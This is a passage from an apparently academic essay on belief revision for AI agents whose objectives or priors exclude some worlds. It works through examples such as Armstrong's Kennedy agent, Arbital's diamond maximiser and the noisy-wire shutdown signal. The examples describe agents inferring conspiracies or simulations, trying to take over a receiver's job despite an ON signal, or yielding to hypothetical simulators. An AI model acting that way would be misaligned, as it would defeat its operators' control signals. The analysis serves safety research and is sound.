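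Mandik's argument is a good one against believing any one detailed theory. It is less useful for predicting what the Kennedy agent will infer, because the agent adds together the probabilities of all the conspiracies that fit the evidence. The details also lower a theory's probability much less than a large coincidence does. If each of the seven attitudes had an even chance given the others, including all of them would make the theory 128 times less probable, whereas noise that spells a particular 100-digit code is 10^30 times less probable than noise that spells anything at all. The argument does imply that the agent will be unsure who the conspirators are and what they want, which makes its actions harder to predict.

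### When normal forecasts do not lead to normal actions

The forecasts will not converge if none of the surviving explanations leads to normal forecasts. An agent that can imagine only careless conspirators will forever assign a 20% chance each year to the conspiracy being exposed. Armstrong expects the agent to find a possible world where everything looks as if the assassination had happened, provided the real world is complex and random enough. That seems reasonable for a single death, but it depends on the range of hypotheses the designer allows.

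The agent's forecasts for next year can also be normal when its forecasts for later years are not. Suppose it considers two possible conspiracies. In one, the conspirators plan to reveal Kennedy's survival on the hundredth anniversary of the shooting, and in the other, they plan to keep it secret forever. No evidence before that date distinguishes between the two, so the agent's forecast for the anniversary depends entirely on its priors.

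Even an agent with perfectly normal forecasts may act abnormally, because many decisions depend on facts it will never observe. If Oswald had lived to stand trial, a juror who believed in the exploding head could have correctly predicted every exhibit and witness statement. The juror would still have acquitted Oswald of murder, since on this account the shot missed. An agent that believed in the perfect conspiracy would make the same predictions, but it might try to bargain with the hidden group it thought could fool every investigator, or avoid offending that group.

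Untried actions cause another problem, because the agent's forecasts have converged only on what happens when people behave as they have so far. If the agent is considering something new, such as opening Kennedy's grave, the conspiracy and coincidence hypotheses may predict different results, and past observations don't show which prediction is right.

An agent with accurate beliefs and a restricted objective makes normal forecasts from the start. Its abnormal reasoning shows up only in how it ranks its actions, so a designer would need to examine its choices to detect the problem, preferably in cases where the target worlds and the ordinary world call for different actions.

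### How side assumptions protect a central belief

The Kennedy agent does an extreme version of what ordinary reasoners do. Hardly any belief implies a prediction by itself. "Kennedy is alive" conflicts with a photograph of Kennedy's body only on the assumption that the photograph is genuine, so a person who sees it can give up either belief. In philosophy of science, the Quine–Duhem problem is how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and its side assumptions. *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (Strevens, 2001) proposed a solution based on probability.

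Write h for the central belief and a for the side assumption. Suppose the evidence shows that h and a are not both true, and has no other effect. Then h survives only in the worlds where a is false. Dividing the probability of those worlds by the probability of all the worlds that remain gives

P(h | evidence) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Some invented values show how much protection a side assumption can provide.

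| Prior of central belief | Probability of side assumption, given central belief | Central belief after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

A central belief with a high prior loses little probability if the side assumption was already doubtful. In the last row, which corresponds to the Kennedy agent, the central belief has a probability of one, so it loses none, and the agent entirely rejects a side assumption that had seemed 99.9% certain. If the side assumption also had a probability of one, the formula would give zero divided by zero.

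*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses this formula to argue that people who resist contrary evidence are not necessarily irrational. In the 1840s, irregularities in the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams blamed the assumption that there were no further planets, and observers found Neptune where the calculations had put it. Le Verrier then explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier could not have considered that theory because it did not yet exist, so he chose the best explanation available.

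The formula also helps predict whether an agent will choose a hidden cause or a coincidence. It assumes that once the agent gives up the side assumption, its replacement predicts the evidence with near certainty. Gershman points out that this requires hypotheses that leave little to chance. A particular photograph is nearly certain if a forger wanted to produce it, but random damage to the film is very unlikely to look like Kennedy's body. People seem to prefer explanations that leave little to chance. In an experiment by Schulz and Sommerville, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was interfering with it. An agent with similar expectations would infer a conspiracy more readily than a coincidence.

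Gershman describes an experiment in which telling people that someone might tamper with the evidence changed how much they learned from it. The players chose between two mines in search of gold. In one version, a bandit sometimes replaced whatever was in the mine with rocks, and in another, a tycoon sometimes replaced it with gold. The players did not know when this was happening. They learned less from finding rocks when a bandit might have put them there, as the theory predicts.

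An AI model could reason in a similar way. Suppose its instructions describe its surroundings as a simulation, but the surroundings are real, and the model discounts the evidence that they are. This would be explaining away, in which the model keeps a strong initial belief by attributing the contrary evidence to something else. It would not show that the model had a restricted objective, because a model with a restricted objective could be quite sure that its surroundings were real and still act as if they were simulated. Enough evidence would correct a model that was explaining things away, unless its initial belief was completely certain, but would not correct a model that had nothing at stake in the real world.

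### A diamond maximiser limited to classical atoms

Le Verrier's mistake about Mercury came from a missing theory. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme example of this with the diamond maximiser mentioned earlier. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. To make sure the machine can always count such atoms, they let it consider only universes made of classical atoms, which have no parts.

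The machine is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and favours the simpler ones. This variant considers only simulated atomic universes below a certain program length and running time. A fixed rule converts the simulated light falling on its webcam into the data it expects to receive. Arbital calls the example unrealistic and gives the machine vast computing power to isolate a single difficulty.

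When the machine runs in the real universe, it soon encounters the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude, as people would, that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses contains anything smaller than an atom. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the data is an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls the webcam accordingly. The webcam is still made of classical atoms in this hypothesis, because the fixed rule requires it.

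The machine's forecasts may be excellent, because a simulation of quantum physics predicts the same laboratory results as quantum physics does. But the carbon in the laboratory now counts as data inside the giant computer, so turning it into diamond achieves nothing by the machine's standard. The machine will instead try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to. The machine might look for ways to influence whoever runs the computer, or for flaws in the computer itself.

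A machine that accepted quantum physics would behave the same way if its utility function were constant in every universe without basic carbon atoms. This second design is an agent with a restricted objective, and Arbital treats the two designs as functionally identical. As before, the equivalence would fail if no target world had a positive probability, which could happen if the limits on program length or running time were too tight for the giant computer.

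A commenter on the page objected that the problem is an artefact of the example. To the commenter, writing a model of the world by hand and then pointing to the diamond in it seemed a dead end anyway, and a system that had learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions could use the same learning after a change in its physics. This is a serious objection to treating the diamond maximiser as a likely design, but it doesn't affect the prediction of what such a machine would infer. The obvious repair, which Arbital calls utility rebinding, is to let the machine reinterpret "carbon" in terms of the new physics, but according to the page, there is no known formula for doing so.

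Writing today's physics into the agent would not be enough either. According to Arbital, the accepted picture of what the universe is made of has been stable for less than a century, and something else may underlie quantum fields. Realistic systems might run into a similar problem long before they discovered new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamond in their own models.

### Comparing the explanations in bits

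The Kennedy agent ended with a coincidence and the diamond maximiser with a simulation. The reason is easier to see if we measure improbability in bits. An explanation with probability p has an improbability of log2(1/p) bits, so each extra bit halves the probability, and multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits. Agents like AIXI base their priors on program length, and each additional bit of program roughly halves the prior, so bits can measure both the complexity of a theory and the luck it needs.

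In the wire example, a false reading starts with a penalty of 20 bits and gains another 3.3 for each check it survives. The undetectable forger has a fixed penalty of 50 bits, and the coincidence has a fixed penalty of 100. The agent acts on the explanation with the lowest total penalty. Apart from rounding, these are the earlier results in a different unit.

The same method applies to the diamond maximiser. Suppose the universe consists of classical atoms, and chance alone makes every quantum experiment come out as quantum mechanics predicts. To use invented numbers, suppose each observation requires 10 bits of luck, and the giant computer, including the quantum laws it simulates, takes a million bits to describe.

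| Explanation | Bits to begin with | Bits for each observation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical atoms and coincidence | 0 | 10 |
| Classical atoms and a simulator | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The coincidence needs fewer bits for the first 100,000 observations, and the simulator needs fewer after that. An instrument that recorded a thousand observations a second would reach that point in 100 seconds. If the simulator needed a billion bits, it would take about 28 hours. The machine's designers can therefore predict which explanation it will eventually favor without knowing how complicated the simulator is.

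Kennedy's death is different because it happened once. An exploding head may require an enormous number of bits, but only once. Everything afterwards, including the autopsy, the funeral and the historians' accounts, follows from the death in the ordinary way and requires no extra bits. Armstrong uses the term "scrambling point" for the moment when such a miracle joins a different past to the familiar future. A human conspiracy, by contrast, needs more bits for each witness it has to fool or recruit, until it is powerful enough to control everything the agent sees.

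Suppose instead that the agent gave a probability of zero to bullets ever killing anyone. It could attribute the first fatal shooting, and perhaps the second, to coincidence. But every further death would need another coincidence, and a hidden cause that kills people whenever bullets hit them would soon be a more probable explanation. Similarly, an agent that has ruled out a law of nature would need endless coincidences to explain what it observes, so it infers a mechanism that produces all the exceptions.

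The contrast between events and laws is only a guide, because the agent's inference depends on the total number of bits each explanation needs. An agent that saw only a few thousand quantum observations could go on attributing them to chance. A single event can also need so much luck that a simulator would require fewer bits. If the operators sent a message of ten million random digits down the noisy wire instead of a 100-digit code, and the agent saw it arrive intact, a coincidence would require ten million bits. An agent that needed only one million bits to suppose it was in a simulation where noise had overwritten the message would infer the simulation instead.

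### Simulators with something to gain

If the agent acts as if it were in a simulation, its behaviour will depend on what it thinks the simulators want. Arbital warns that distant superintelligences could exploit this by predictably deciding to simulate many AIs with the same information as the real one. The real AI could not tell whether it was one of the copies, so the most probable cause of its observations would be whatever the superintelligences chose.

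The forum post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* uses an oracle to illustrate the danger. People ask the oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having fought a war with neighbouring aliens or of having given in to their demands. By any normal calculation, the war would turn out better. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a low-compute simulation, run by a civilisation that wants to influence the decisions of real oracles. It guesses that such civilisations are more likely to share the aliens' values than human values. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, because it expects the simulators to show it that result if it recommends giving in.

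The post's author thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability instead of an expected value. The decision matters much more in the real world than in a small simulation, so somebody who weighs outcomes by their importance will act as if the world were real, even while believing that it probably isn't.

An agent with a restricted objective may not have this protection. The diamond maximiser has nothing at stake in a world without basic carbon atoms, so when it weighs outcomes by importance, it considers only the universe outside the simulator. The simulators' wishes could then matter to it no matter how improbable the simulators were. But simulators who lived in a quantum universe like ours could not exploit the machine, because it doesn't care about any world that contains them. Only its ideas about hypothetical beings in universes made of classical atoms would influence it.

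How much weight such beings get depends on the prior. The Solomonoff prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, but it also counts the bits needed to locate the observer within the universe. Simulators could reduce the number of those bits by running their simulation somewhere easy to describe. The post's author finds this way of weighting observers very strange but has no better one to offer. The author also doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the near or intermediate term, since there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

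## Choosing a revision rule for evidence that had probability zero

Counting bits works only if every explanation has a positive probability. An explanation with probability zero would need infinitely many bits, and if the evidence rules out everything except such explanations, conditioning divides zero by zero. The agent then needs some other rule for revising its beliefs. Philosophers, logicians and game theorists have developed five main accounts of how to do this. (Rules that take over when the evidence was merely very improbable, such as a 2026 proposal for causal models, raise separate questions.)

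### Five worlds and an impossible reading

In the noisy-wire example, the agent's utility varies only if noise has overwritten the operators' signal. Suppose its designers have made the agent certain that noise will replace ON with another code, and that the instrument will display that code. The instrument then shows ON. All the numbers in this example, including the utilities below, are invented.

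| World | Instrument shows | Take over the receiver's job | Dismantle the preparations | Appeal to simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other code: noise replaced ON with a different code | Not ON | 10 | −1 | −2 |
| Ordinary: ON got through untouched | ON | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False reading: noise replaced ON with a different code, and someone rigged the instrument | ON | 10 | −1 | −2 |
| Coincidence: noise happened to spell ON | ON | −5 | −1 | −2 |
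| Simulation: noise overwrote the signal in an outside reality, where someone simulates the wire and displays ON | ON | −5 | −1 | 6 |

In this example, a false reading counts as a conspiracy because it means someone has falsified the evidence. Each of the last three worlds favours a different action, so the agent's choice shows which explanation it is acting on. The agent's prior gives "other code" a probability of one. The reading rules that world out, so conditioning has no probability left to rescale.

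### Starting from conditional probabilities

The usual theory begins with unconditional probabilities and derives conditional ones from them. A conditional probability system begins with the conditional ones. The designer writes down a distribution for each body of evidence the agent might receive, including evidence with probability zero. As Halpern defines them, these distributions must obey three rules:

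P(U | U) = 1

P(V or W | U) = P(V | U) + P(W | U), if V and W cannot both happen

P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U), if V is part of X and X is part of U

When P(X | U) is positive, the last rule is the usual ratio formula rearranged. When P(X | U) is zero, P(V | X) still has a value because the designer supplied one.

A Popper function is a conditional probability system with extra requirements about which events the agent can condition on. For example, if it can condition on one event, it can condition on any event that contains it. *Popper Functions* (Koons, 2025) lists a version for sentences instead of events. That version allows conditions so absurd that every sentence has probability one given them, so a program that conditioned on a contradiction would believe every sentence instead of crashing.

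Here is one system for the five worlds.

| What the agent learns | Its distribution |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Other code 1 |
| The instrument shows ON | Ordinary 1 |
| It shows ON, and noise overwrote the signal | False reading 0.9, simulation 0.1 |
| It shows ON, noise overwrote the signal, nobody rigged the instrument, and there is no simulation | Coincidence 1 |

The rules partly constrain these entries. The third row gives odds of 9 to 1 for a false reading over a simulation, so the multiplication rule requires the same odds if the agent learns only that one of those two worlds is real. But the rules do not connect the first row to any of the others. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, points out that any two Popper functions over the same events can be combined by using the first wherever the condition has positive probability and the second wherever it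 has probability zero. The resulting "frankenfunction" is also a Popper function.

Only the multiplication rule could connect the two halves, and it does so only when U has positive probability and X, a part of U, has probability zero. Then P(V | U) and P(X | U) are both zero, so the rule holds for any value of P(V | X). The designers could therefore keep the first row and replace the rest with a system in which coincidence comes before the false reading.

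Pruss calls this disconnection a problem. It is practical as well as philosophical, because the two systems make the same forecasts and accept the same bets until something with probability zero happens. A designer who tested the agent only on evidence to which it assigned positive probability could not tell which system the agent used.

### Ordered lists and infinitesimals

A lexicographic probability is an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions. To choose between two actions, the agent compares their expected utilities under the first distribution and uses each later distribution only to break ties left by the earlier ones. To condition on evidence, it removes every distribution that gives the evidence probability zero and conditions each of the others.

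Halpern gives an intuitive reading of such a list. The agent has a main hypothesis about how the world works and a series of fallbacks, and it moves to the next fallback when it observes something that the current hypothesis ruled out. For the five worlds, a suitable list is

1. Other code 1
2. Ordinary 1
3. False reading 0.9, simulation 0.1
4. Coincidence 1

After the instrument shows ON, the agent removes the first distribution and the other three remain in order.

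The third account keeps a single distribution but allows probabilities that are infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Write ε for one such number. Then ε² is infinitely smaller than ε, and ε³ is infinitely smaller again. The same beliefs become

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Other code | 1 − ε − ε² − ε³ |
| Ordinary | ε |
| False reading | 0.9ε² |
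| Simulation | 0.1ε² |
| Coincidence | ε³ |

No world has probability exactly zero, so the agent can use the ratio formula again. The reading ON has probability ε + ε² + ε³. Dividing by this gives the ordinary world a probability infinitesimally below one and the false reading a probability of about 0.9ε.

Computer programs can work with infinitesimals. *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) uses only numbers that are one polynomial in ε divided by another, so a computer can store their coefficients. To check whether such a number is positive, the computer puts the denominator in a standard form, then looks at the sign of the coefficient on the lowest power of ε in the numerator.

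### When the three accounts are equivalent

Hammond proves that, on a finite set of worlds, conditional probability systems correspond one to one with lists in which no world appears in more than one distribution, provided the agent can condition on any event that contains at least one world. The proof includes a method for turning a system into a list. The first distribution covers the worlds that are not infinitely less probable than any other world. Those worlds are then set aside, and the same step is repeated on the rest until none are left. For the table of conditional probabilities above, this method gives the four-part list.

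Halpern extends the result to Popper functions that allow fewer conditions. He also presents a proof, originally by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that the correspondence holds on infinite sets if probabilities are countably additive, meaning that for any sequence of non-overlapping events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without that assumption, the correspondence can fail. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with every number equally likely. A Popper function can represent this by giving each number in any finite set of k numbers a probability of 1/k, given that the pick is in the set. A list would have to contain a distribution that gave every whole number the same positive probability, and those probabilities would add up to more than one.

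Lists and infinitesimals are also equivalent on finite sets, in the sense that they can produce the same rankings of actions. Halpern shows that on infinite sets, infinitesimals can express some preferences that no list can.

The relation between Popper functions and infinitesimals is looser. Rounding each infinitesimal conditional probability to the nearest real number always produces a Popper function. Conversely, Brickhill and Horsten (2016) prove in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to an infinitesimal probability function of one well-behaved kind. Their proof sometimes has to represent each world by an infinite set of points, because in their theory the probability of one world given a pair that includes it is always an ordinary positive number, so no single world can be infinitely less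 probable than another.

Brickhill and Horsten conclude that the three accounts are, in a good sense, interchangeable. Halpern is more cautious, because rounding can discard information that matters for decisions. For example, a fair coin and a coin whose probability of heads is 1/2 + ε both round to the same Popper function. But an agent that uses infinitesimals will prefer to bet on heads with the second coin, and will switch to tails if tails pays even slightly more. No Popper function leads to that pattern of choices.

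This would have little practical importance for most agents, but it matters much more for an agent with a restricted objective, because rounding can remove every world that agent cares about.

### An agent that ties and an agent that descends

Suppose two agents share the beliefs above and see the instrument show ON. One uses only its conditional distribution given that evidence, which puts all the probability on the ordinary world. All three actions have zero utility there, so they tie.

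The other agent has lexicographic preferences. It calculates an expected utility for each action under each remaining distribution.

| Action | Ordinary | False reading or simulation | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the receiver's job | 0 | 8.5 | −5 |
| Dismantle the preparations | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Appeal to simulators | 0 | −1.2 | −2 |

The actions tie in the first column, so the agent moves to the second, where taking over is best by a wide margin. The agent never reaches the coincidence. Although it is certain that the receiver is running, it tries to take over the receiver's job.

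The general result follows from applying the earlier expected-utility formula to each remaining distribution in turn. If a distribution gives target worlds no probability, every action has the same expected utility and the agent moves to the next distribution. At the first distribution that gives target worlds positive probability, the constant utility of the other worlds cancels as before, and the agent acts on the relative probabilities of the target worlds under that distribution. It uses later distributions only to break any remaining ties. As in the ordinary case, this assumes that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities.

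An agent that uses infinitesimals does the same. Its remaining probability after the reading is about ε. Because ε is positive, Armstrong and O'Rourke's cancellation works exactly as it does for a probability of one in a trillion. The agent effectively disbelieves in a world even though it gives that world a probability infinitesimally less than one.

The first agent's conditional probability system also contains a distribution for "the instrument shows ON, and noise overwrote the signal", so the agent has the information it needs. It would take over the receiver's job too if its decision rule used that distribution. The equivalence theorems concern how to represent beliefs, so a designer who knows that two representations are equivalent still has to find out which part of them the agent uses to choose.

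Lexicographic preferences make the agent very sensitive to small errors in its utility function. If taking over used a little electricity, and the designers had forgotten to exclude electricity use from the utility function in the ordinary world, the first column might show −0.001 for taking over and zero for the other two actions. The agent would then reject taking over, however much it could gain in its target worlds.

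### How fast each probability vanishes

A designer might hope to avoid choosing an order by starting with small positive probabilities and letting them shrink to zero. But the result depends on how fast each one shrinks, as it did when the forecasting system's designers kept improving its log. Suppose world a has probability 1/n and world b has probability 1/n², with the rest of the probability on other worlds. Then

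P(a | a or b) = (1/n) / (1/n + 1/n²) = n/(n + 1)

This is 0.9 when n is 9 and 0.999 when n is 999, so the agent approaches certainty in a as n grows. If the rates are swapped, the probability of a is 1/(n + 1), and the agent approaches certainty in b. If a has rate 1/n and b has rate 3/n, the probability of a is always 25%. If the two rates swap each time n increases by one, the conditional probability jumps back and forth and has no limit.

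If a is the false reading and b the coincidence, an agent whose designers chose the first sequence will act as if there is a conspiracy, and one whose designers chose the second will act as if the evidence arose by chance. Hammond suggests treating ε as a fixed sequence that converges to zero, such as 1/n. Writing ε for one world and ε² for another therefore states how fast each probability goes to zero but doesn't justify those rates.

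Game theorists encountered this problem because players must plan for moves that nobody is supposed to make. In an example from Hammond, the first player can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn. The second player then chooses between 2 for both and 0 for both. If the second player plans to choose 0, the first player does best to stop, and the plan doesn't lower the second player's payoff because the turn never comes. The two plans are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing plans alone. But a second player who did get the turn would choose 2.

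The economist Reinhard Selten proposed giving every possible move a small positive probability, as if each player's hand might tremble, and then letting these probabilities go to zero. The second player now has to allow for getting a turn, and so plans to choose 2. In this game, any sequence of trembles gives the same answer. But suppose the first player could pass the turn by either of two slips, and the second player could not see which one occurred. The best reply might then depend on which slip's probability went to zero more slowly. An equilibrium passes Selten's test if it survives at least one sequence of trembles, so several equilibria that rely on different sequences can pass.

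Roger Myerson, another game theorist, proposed a stricter test in which players make more damaging mistakes far less often than less damaging ones. This gives a reason for choosing one error rate over another. It might help with forgers, who presumably prefer cheap forgeries to expensive ones, but it doesn't help with gas molecules that spell ON, because molecules have no payoffs.

The order might also come from counting failures. If each independent failure has probability ε, a world that needs two has probability ε² and comes later than a world that needs one. Hammond shows that lists and conditional probability systems cannot always support this reasoning. Suppose two independent safeguards each have zero probability of failing, and the agent learns that exactly one has failed. Any division of its confidence between them, from 0 to 1, is consistent with the probabilities the system assigns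 to each safeguard separately. With infinitesimals, the designer can assign ε to one safeguard's failure and ε² to the other's, then get the answer by ordinary multiplication. For this reason, Hammond argues that decision theory and game theory need infinitesimals. But the designer still has to decide which safeguard gets ε².

### Ranks and orders without probabilities

The two remaining accounts do without probabilities. A ranking function, which Spohn introduced, gives each world a whole number that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world must have rank zero. The rank of an event is the lowest rank of any world in it, and the agent believes a statement if every world where it is false has a rank above zero. When the agent learns E with certainty, it discards the worlds that conflict with E and subtracts E's rank from the ranks of the others:

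rank(w | E) = rank(w) − rank(E)

Ranks behave much like the powers of ε in the infinitesimal account, so the five worlds get these ranks:

| World | Before the reading | After ON | After ON, given that noise overwrote the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other code | 0 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | Ruled out |
| False reading | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coincidence | 3 | 2 | 1 |

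The agent believes that ON got through. If it supposes that noise overwrote the signal, it believes that there was either a false reading or a simulation, but the ranks do not determine how to weigh one against the other. It cannot calculate an expected utility without those weights, so it needs another rule for choosing an action. If it picks the action with the best worst case, it dismantles its preparations, because the worst case is −1 for dismantling, −2 for appealing to simulators and −5 for taking over. It would also dismantle them if it believed in the coincidence, so an observer could easily misread its reasons.

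Spohn's method also lets the designer set how firmly the agent accepts the evidence. If the agent accepts ON with a firmness of one, it keeps "other code" and gives it rank one, level with the false reading and the simulation. The agent then allows that it may be wrong about what the instrument showed. This can matter a great deal to an agent with a restricted objective, because "other code" is one of its target worlds.

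AGM belief revision is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had been working on the connection between belief change and conditional sentences. The model represents beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences.

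The AGM postulates specify how this set should change when the agent accepts a new sentence. The agent must believe the new sentence afterwards, and its beliefs must be consistent unless that sentence contradicts itself. If the new sentence is compatible with what the agent already believes, the agent should add it and give up nothing. Sentences that mean the same thing must lead to the same result. Further postulates deal with combinations of sentences.

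Adam Grove later proved that a rule satisfies all the postulates exactly when it works by ordering worlds. The worlds that fit the agent's current beliefs are nearest, and after each revision the agent believes whatever is true in all the nearest worlds that fit the new sentence. Philosophers use similar orders for statements about what would have happened, but there the reasoner need not come to believe the result. With the same order as before, an agent that accepts "the instrument shows ON" believes that ON got through. It gives up its false belief about the noise without inferring any conspiracy. If its objective covers only worlds with noise, it also believes that nothing it does matters.

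Makinson later proposed screened revision, which protects a set of core beliefs. If a new sentence contradicts the core, the agent rejects the sentence and keeps all its beliefs. Otherwise it accepts the sentence and revises its other beliefs as needed, leaving the core unchanged.

Suppose the core belief is that noise overwrote the signal. The reading ON is compatible with this, so the agent accepts it. The nearest world would be the ordinary one, but the core excludes it, so the agent comes to believe in a false reading or a simulation. Armstrong's Kennedy agent reasons similarly from the core belief that nobody ever assassinated Kennedy. Screened revision thus selects the same worlds as the descending agent, but the descending agent keeps its accurate beliefs.

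A designer could add "nobody rigged the instrument" and "this is not a simulation" to the core. The agent would then infer that noise had spelled ON by coincidence, because no other explanation would be left. Adding "noise did not spell ON" would leave no world that fits both the core and the reading, so the agent would reject the reading and go on believing that the instrument showed something else. Protecting more beliefs can therefore stop the agent from inferring a conspiracy, but protecting too many makes it deny what it sees.

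### Readings from an infinite range

A table of five worlds is finite, so it avoids a difficulty that Easwaran raises about assigning a conditional probability to every pair of events. In an infinite space, such as the points Hájek's dart could hit, a function P(A | B) that depends only on A and B conflicts with the natural extension of additivity to infinite cases. One has to either give up some of that additivity or accept that P(A | B) also depends on the set of alternatives B belongs to.

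A random point on a globe shows how the alternatives can matter even when the agent learns the same fact. Suppose the agent learns that the point is on a particular half-circle from pole to pole. If the alternatives were the other lines of longitude, the half-circle is the limit of ever thinner wedges that are widest at the equator, and the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2. The half-circle is also half of a great circle. If the alternatives were the circles parallel to that great circle, the half-circle is the limit of ever thinner bands of even width, and the probability is 60/180, or 1/3.

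Ignoring the alternatives causes a different problem. Suppose two people each pick a whole number, with every number equally likely. Given either person's number, only finitely many numbers are as small or smaller, so the other person's number is almost certainly larger. An agent with these conditional probabilities knows in advance that it will become almost certain of opposite answers depending on which number it looks at.

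Someone who chose which reading an agent saw first could use such a pattern to manipulate an agent that had to explain "impossible" readings. Easwaran's preferred remedy keeps countable additivity and makes conditional probability relative to a set of alternatives. Requiring a designer to specify this set seems reasonable, since in the usual applications the conditions do form one, such as all the values an instrument might have displayed. But if the instruments give readings on a continuous scale, a designer who specifies only a conditional probability for every pair of events has left out the set of alternatives. This doesn't affect the five-world example, because its set of worlds is finite.

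### No axioms put the worlds in order

Each rule leads to a conspiracy under a slightly different condition.

| Rule | What the designer has to supply | When a conspiracy appears |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability system | A distribution for each body of evidence | The agent uses the distribution for target worlds, and it favours the false reading |
| Lexicographic probability | The order of the distributions | The false reading is in an earlier distribution than the other surviving target worlds |
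| Infinitesimal probability | A power of ε for each world | The false reading has the lowest power among them |
| Ranking function | A rank for each world | The false reading has the lowest rank among them |
| AGM revision | An order of worlds | The false reading is nearer than every other world that fits the evidence, including the ordinary one |
| Screened revision | An order of worlds and a core | The false reading is the nearest world that fits both the evidence and the core |

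When several worlds share the same level, their weights and the agent's payoffs also matter, as they did for the false reading and the simulation.

Three target worlds remain possible after the reading, and they can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. The false reading ranks first alone in three of these rankings, the coincidence in three, and the simulation in three. The other four have a tie for first place. All 13 rankings are compatible with the axioms of every account.

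Adding more axioms of the same kind would not help, because they never refer to what happens in a particular world. If a set of beliefs satisfies them, it must still satisfy them after the false reading and the coincidence are swapped throughout, since nothing in the axioms distinguishes the two worlds. Such axioms could at most require a tie. To rank the coincidence strictly ahead of the conspiracy, a designer has to use information about instruments, forgers and gases.

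A designer who has that information often won't need any of these rules. Someone who knows enough about forgers and noise to rank them can usually also give them rough positive probabilities, and then ordinary conditioning works, at least when the list of worlds is finite. The rules are most useful when the designer can defend a ranking but not the numbers. None of these rules can rank an explanation that the designer never put on the list.

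## Replacing the agent's model after very improbable evidence

Under the rules so far, an agent moves between worlds that its designer has already ranked. But people whose theory has failed badly often replace it. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, gives the example of an investor whose economic model gave a financial crisis a very small but positive probability. When a crisis comes, the investor could condition on it, or could decide the model was wrong from the start and look for another.

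### A threshold and a prior over priors

Ortoleva, an economist, turned the second reaction into a rule. The agent has several possible priors, which are different probability distributions over the same worlds. It also has a prior over priors, which measures how plausible it finds each one, and a threshold between zero and one. The rule has four steps:

1. The agent adopts the most plausible prior and acts on that one alone.
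2. When evidence arrives, the agent checks what probability its prior gave to that evidence. If the probability is above the threshold, the agent conditions as usual.
3. Otherwise, it returns to the prior over priors and conditions that instead, multiplying the plausibility of each prior by the probability it gave the evidence.
4. It adopts the prior that now scores highest, conditions it on the evidence, and acts on the result.

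Suppose a technician has told the grain forecasting system that its line is down. The system considers three models, with numbers invented for this example. The four worlds are the same as before: a reader (A), an erased message with a correct log (B), an intruder (C) and a second fault (D).

| Model | Plausibility | A | B | C | D | Probability of "read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken line | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
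| Working line, perfect log | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Intruder | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The system starts with the broken-line model. The log then shows "read", which had a probability of 0.01 under that model. If the threshold is 0.05, the system drops the model. The three models' scores are now 0.009, 0.072 and 0.016, so the system adopts the working-line model and becomes certain that an operator read its message. With a threshold of 0.005, it would have kept the broken-line model and put the probability that an operator read the message at only 20%. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages all three models from the start, would now put it at 76%.

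Ortoleva defends using one model at a time, which may look irrational, by arguing that estimating every model takes a lot of resources and that considering too many can make predictions worse by fitting chance patterns in the data. If the threshold is zero, the agent conditions whenever it can and changes its prior only after evidence with probability zero, so the rule also covers the cases in the previous section.

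Ortoleva's rule has an equivalent form without a threshold. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) prove that an agent following the rule behaves as if it moved to the closest distribution that fits the evidence, for some way of measuring distance. Conditional probability systems are a special case of this closest-distribution rule. The measure of distance can determine whether the agent acts on a conspiracy hypothesis. Conditioning the broken-line model leaves the intruder with a quarter of the probability in the target worlds C and D, so a system that cares only about those worlds refines its forecast. Minimizing ordinary straight-line distance instead divides the lost 0.99 of probability equally among the surviving worlds. This raises the intruder's share to almost half, so the system checks its data for tampering.

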